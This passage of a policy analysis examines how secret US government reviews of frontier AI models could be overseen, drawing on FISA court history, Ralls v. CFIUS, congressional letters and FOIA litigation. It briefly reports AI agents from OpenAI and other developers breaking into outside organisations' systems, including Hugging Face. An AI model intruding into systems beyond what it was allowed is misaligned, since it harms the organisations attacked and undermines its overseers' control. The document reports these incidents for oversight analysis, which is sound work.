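Defenders who can't get a restricted American model can use an open-weight one instead. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same systems could stop millions of other attacks. A critic in that article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put an open model to work in a crisis and most hospitals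 do not. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that GLM-5.2 could also cost as little as a quarter of what comparable American models did, and that American restrictions were making open models more appealing.

### Where secrecy adds protection

Publishing a restriction does not shorten the time it keeps a capability from rivals. Z.ai didn't need to know the NSA's threshold to train GLM-5.3, and it would not have been slowed down if Anthropic had published its criteria for choosing partners. The 40-bit limit on encryption exports failed because foreign companies could write strong encryption themselves, and a classified limit would have failed for the same reason.

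Secrecy about training methods probably slows rivals, but companies already keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. A developer could also hide that a model has a new ability. Competitors learned from Anthropic's announcement in April that a language model could build sophisticated exploits on its own, which may have encouraged some to try. But Anthropic could hardly have recruited about 50 organisations to fix their software without telling them why.

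Secret test questions can also keep officials from ending a restriction too early. Irregular's finding about remembered code suggests that officials who test a rival's model on public code may overestimate its ability and wrongly conclude that the rival has caught up.

The strongest case for secrecy involves the details of software flaws that users have not yet patched. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect people who update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It made an exception for some bugs found with Mythos Preview because of the public interest in them. This kind of secrecy covers a specific fact and can end once most users have updated. But it is becoming less effective for open-source software, because a model like GLM-5.3 can work out the flaw from the published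 fix. Mozilla has responded by releasing small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, so that attackers have less time between the published fix and the update.

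## How secret decisions can be reviewed by courts, Congress and the public

Someone needs to check secret decisions even when the secrecy is justified. The NSA's benchmark may rate a harmless model as dangerous, which could deprive defenders of a useful tool, or it may miss a dangerous model that attackers could then use. Developers and customers would normally point out such mistakes, but they can't examine a classified test, so a small number of judges, legislators and officials with clearances have to find them.

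### The double black box and secret law

*The Double Black Box* (2025), by Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, explains why national security agencies' use of AI is hard to oversee. The outer box is the agencies, whose work is mostly classified. The inner box is AI, because even its makers often can't explain why a system gave a particular answer. An analyst may act on a recommendation she doesn't understand, and the committees and courts that oversee her agency know less than she does, so it is hard for anyone to tell whether the agency is acting lawfully and competently.

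Deeks is mainly concerned with agencies that use AI themselves, for example to choose targets. Under Executive Order 14409, officials judge AI that companies have built, but the model's opacity and the government's secrecy both remain. Nobody can fully explain why a model solves one hacking task and fails another, and models sometimes succeed by reproducing code from their training data. An outsider who sees neither the tasks nor the attempts can't tell whether a model succeeded through skill or by reproducing that code.

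In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed failing to publish rules as one way a ruler can fail to make law. If people can't read a rule, they can't follow it or show that an official has misapplied it, and voters can't ask their representatives to amend it. This objection to secret rules is weaker against secret facts. For example, a court can keep an informant's name secret and still convict someone under a published law.

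Because the framework is voluntary, officials could say that it isn't law. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes tend to become expected standards once most of an industry has joined. The firm also points out that the public gets no chance to comment on classified criteria.

Defenders of secrecy argue that people with clearances can read the rules on the public's behalf. Members of the congressional intelligence committees, judges and inspectors general (agencies' internal watchdogs) already do this for other secret programmes. They can examine evidence that officials can't publish, such as an undisclosed flaw in a router. But they depend on the agency to tell them what exists, they can rarely consult outside experts, and they can't tell voters what they find.

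In an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), Deeks suggested that technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies could also act as checks. Anthropic acted as a check in June when it told the public about the export order. But companies may have little reason to expose a process that benefits them. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the largest developers stand to gain from the framework because they help design it and can use it with the White House to protect their market position.

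### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

The United States has tested review by cleared insiders since 1978, when Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve surveillance of suspected foreign spies and international terrorists. The Chief Justice selects its members from among ordinary federal judges. Officials can't warn a suspect about a wiretap, so for most of the court's history the judges heard only the government's side, in secret.

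From 1979 to 2012 the judges approved more than 33,000 applications and refused 11, so critics called the court a rubber stamp. That label was a little unfair, because the presiding judge reported in 2013 that about a quarter of the applications in a recent three-month period were substantially changed or withdrawn after the judges questioned them.

The court did worse on a question of law. From 2006 it let the NSA collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. For seven years nobody argued against this reading of the statute before the judges who were approving the programme. None of those judges wrote a full opinion explaining the reading until August 2013, after Edward Snowden had leaked one of the court's orders. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York, which had heard both sides in public, ruled that the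 statute did not authorise the programme. The question was not easy, since a lower court had ruled the other way.

Members of the intelligence committees knew about the programme too. From 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government had secretly interpreted the law, but secrecy rules stopped him from describing the interpretation, so he could do little about it.

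Congress reformed the court in June 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection and made two changes to how the court works:

- The court keeps a list of at least five outside advisers who are eligible for clearances. It must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate.
- Officials must review every opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law and publish as much of it as practicable, or at least a summary.

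The reforms have worked fairly well on questions of law. In a 2018 case about the FBI's searches of messages collected under a programme aimed at foreigners abroad, outside advisers argued that the FBI had to keep track of which searches concerned Americans. The court agreed in October 2018, a panel of appeal judges upheld that part of the ruling in 2019, and the FBI changed its procedures. The government published the opinions in October 2019, so the public could read the rule and the reasons for it a year after the first ruling.

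The reforms did little to catch factual errors. In 2016 and 2017 judges approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign aide, without appointing an adviser to the court. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, including evidence in Page's favour that the FBI had left out. He then compared 25 other applications with the files meant to support them and found apparent errors in every one, although the department later judged nearly all of the errors minor.

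An outside adviser could similarly help an AI review, for instance by arguing against the government's reading of "export" or "covered frontier model". But an adviser who sees only the agency's summary is unlikely to discover that the agency ran a benchmark badly. The inspector general found the errors by going through the FBI's own files. A reviewer of AI tests would likewise need the model's full results and, ideally, the chance to rerun the test.

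### Ralls and the right to see unclassified evidence

The person affected by a decision is often best placed to find factual errors in it. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court in Washington decided how much of the evidence such a person may see.

CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, is a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four small companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy training area. The committee ordered Ralls to stop building, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the companies, but neither showed Ralls the evidence.

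The court reasoned in three steps:

1. The statute prevents courts from reviewing the President's judgment that a purchase threatens national security. It does not clearly prevent them from reviewing whether the procedure was fair.
2. Ralls owned the wind farm companies under state law once the purchase was complete. The order took away property, so the Constitution's guarantee of due process applied.
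3. The government's interest in security justified withholding classified evidence, but not unclassified evidence.

Ralls was therefore entitled to notice of the decision, the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence before the decision became final. But a company in its position could still receive very little evidence if the important material was classified, and the President could hear its rebuttal and make the same decision. Ralls and the government settled in 2015, so no court judged whether the wind farms were a threat.

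Anthropic had a comparable claim in June. Fable 5 was already on sale, and the company says officials did not give it specific details of their concern. If the Amazon researchers' report on the bypass was unclassified, and officials relied on it, the reasoning in *Ralls* suggests that Anthropic should have been able to see it and respond. The government could have answered that American courts do not recognise a vested right to trade with foreigners. That argument would have been weaker because the order also covered Anthropic's own staff in San Francisco.

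*Ralls* is much less useful to a developer under the voluntary framework. A company that delays a model at officials' request has, on paper, done so voluntarily, so it would struggle to show that the government took anything. A hospital that officials leave off a list of trusted partners has never had the model and can't easily claim it as property. A voluntary scheme can therefore give people fewer procedural rights than a compulsory one, even if officials exert similar pressure.

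### Five questions for an AI review

Courts are unlikely to fill this gap on their own, but officials could fill much of it by publishing the procedure. De Mooy judges any review by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it. The answers to all five could be largely public:

| Question | What officials could publish | What they could keep secret |
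|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA Director decides | The test's tasks and scoring |
| How long can a review last? | When the clock starts, the maximum period, the grounds for extending it, and the possible outcomes | The technical findings behind an extension |
| Who gets early access? | The conditions for admission and how to apply | Names that would attract thieves |
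| How can a developer appeal? | The procedure, the deadlines, and who hears the appeal | The classified part of the reasons |
| What does the public learn? | Yearly figures on reviews and outcomes, and a notice of each restriction | Details of unrepaired flaws |

Publishing the criteria would let developers predict a review, but it wouldn't show whether officials had applied the criteria correctly. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. They would have nearly the same access to the files as the inspector general had in the Page case, though the agencies would still make the final decision. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, so the centres would be less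 independent of the agency whose test they were checking than of Anthropic.

De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model if officials have not decided by the deadline. To restrict it for longer, officials would have to name a legal power and explain why it applied. They would choose from a fixed list of outcomes, ranging from approval to a formal restriction, and give written reasons. The deadline would stop officials from blocking a model by saying nothing. It could also tempt a developer to cooperate slowly so that time runs out before officials can decide, so the period should start only when the government has working access to the model.

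She says the list of approved organisations may be the most consequential part of the process. When she wrote in August, about 100 organisations had access under unpublished criteria, and she expected smaller firms, researchers and civil society groups to have no standing to negotiate for a place. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, a civilian agency, consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on an organisation's function. A hospital could then check whether it qualified without seeing the names of other organisations on the list. Anthropic publishes the conditions for its cyber tiers, which suggests that this is practical.

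De Mooy would give developers who appeal the evidence, reasoning and standard behind the decision, with narrow redactions for national security. Officials would also have to say what the developer could do to end the restriction, and a different government authority would hear the appeal. This goes further than *Ralls*, which requires the government to share the unclassified evidence but provides no appeal on the merits. De Mooy describes the rights she proposes as the minimum in other regulated fields, including medicines, aviation and export controls. Export control is a poor example because the statute shields most decisions from ordinary court review.

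So few companies build frontier models that most readers of the yearly figures would know which model was meant by an entry such as "one model restricted in July". That does no harm if the model was on sale, since its customers will have noticed. If it was unreleased, officials could leave out the entry until the developer announces the model. If officials fail to publish the figures, De Mooy wants them to be required to notify an inspector general or Congress. She would let the whole scheme lapse if the failures continued.

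In October Conner listed three open questions: which models the framework covers, who can read its text, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The third is not among De Mooy's five, but the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests may depend on the answer. Answering it publicly with a yes or no would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

### Letters and hearings

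On 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, wrote to six senior officials. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked nine questions, covering the standards for restricting a model, the legal powers behind a restriction, who decides, and whether a company can rebut the evidence or appeal.

The senators asked which law allows officials to informally request changes to a model while an export penalty is possible, and how officials record those requests. If nobody writes a request down, a court or committee has nothing to examine later.

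The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This format would have made officials separate the information that needs protection from the rest. In their letter, the senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions damage security by driving customers to Chinese models, and noted that one blacklisted Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order. That rise reflects what investors expected and isn't good evidence that customers switched.

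Republicans also asked for more oversight, sometimes of AI companies rather than the government. On 5 August Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Treasury Secretary after unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. According to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), he wanted the administration to consider ways to see more of what such models do. The government would need access to the companies' models to do this, and the public would learn the results only if officials chose to publish them.

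Americans for Responsible Innovation led the September *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which had 28 signatories, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. The signatories accept that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but ask for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argue that Congress needs the text to write a law on the same subject. The White House did not publish the framework. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were now asking how far industry had influenced it.

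Officials can ignore letters like these with few consequences. A committee can subpoena documents and testimony, but the majority party controls that power, and in 2026 Republicans had the majority in both chambers. A hearing can still reveal a good deal, as Jeffrey Kessler's testimony about the Fable order did in July.

The Center for American Progress called for hearings after the August recess on the Fable order, the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the wider review system. If the current Congress refused, the center wanted the next one, which meets in January 2027, to prioritize them. Hickok notes that the executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A committee could still ask that office for an audit, though intelligence agencies have often resisted its auditors.

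### Lawsuits and requests for the framework

Courts have been most useful when the government made a formal decision and had to defend its record. Anthropic won its case over the supply chain designation in August after Judge Lin examined the government's reasons and found them weak. Legion's lawsuit over the Fable order shows how hard it is to review a short restriction, because the restriction soon ended and left nothing for a court to lift. American courts sometimes decide such a case anyway if the dispute is likely to recur and would always end too soon for a ruling. Legion would have to show that it could reasonably expect to be cut off again.

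According to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Sam Hammond requested a copy of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. He argued that the agencies carrying out the order have no executive privilege and that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, made its own request for records on 7 August. On 1 September it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury Departments (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It asked the federal court in Washington for an early order, and Hale reported that it wanted the unclassified records by the end of September. Instead, the two sides reached an agreement that month, and the group narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, the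 documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the government's legal authority.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirmed that the administration had declined to produce the key documents despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what the government listed:

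| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, privilege |
| Draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, confidential business information |

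The list is called a Vaughn index. In a lawsuit of this kind, the government normally has to describe each record it withholds and give a legal reason, so that the other side can argue about documents it has not seen. The public learned from the index alone that the framework is seven pages long.

The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. A White House official had called the framework unclassified in August, and officials had also shown it to several companies. They may have classified it later. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or another designated senior official. A judge could therefore ask who classified the framework and when.

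The privilege for advice that officials receive before a decision may not protect a framework they have adopted and presented to companies. Since 1975 the Supreme Court has not let agencies use that privilege to hide the rules they actually apply, which it called "secret law", and such a framework looks much more like a rule than like advice. The government's best answer is probably that the document is a presidential communication, because the privilege for those communications can cover final documents as well as drafts.

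The government has a stronger case for withholding the draft executive order, since the privilege is meant to protect drafts. But it offered this draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and Gold Eagle. If its search was complete, it found no final document that explains that authority.

According to Bot Mutiny, the index describes the 28 messages as identifying partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. If "cleared" is the government's own word, it is further evidence that officials approved partners and didn't just receive their names. The first message is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 and five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials may have been clearing partners before they had finished writing the procedure. The government says the names came from confidential customer lists, which is a fair reason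 to withhold the names but not any criteria for clearing partners that the messages may contain.

A judge can read the records in private and decide the dispute afresh, but courts usually defer to officials' predictions of harm to national security. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November, and the framework was still unpublished in early December.
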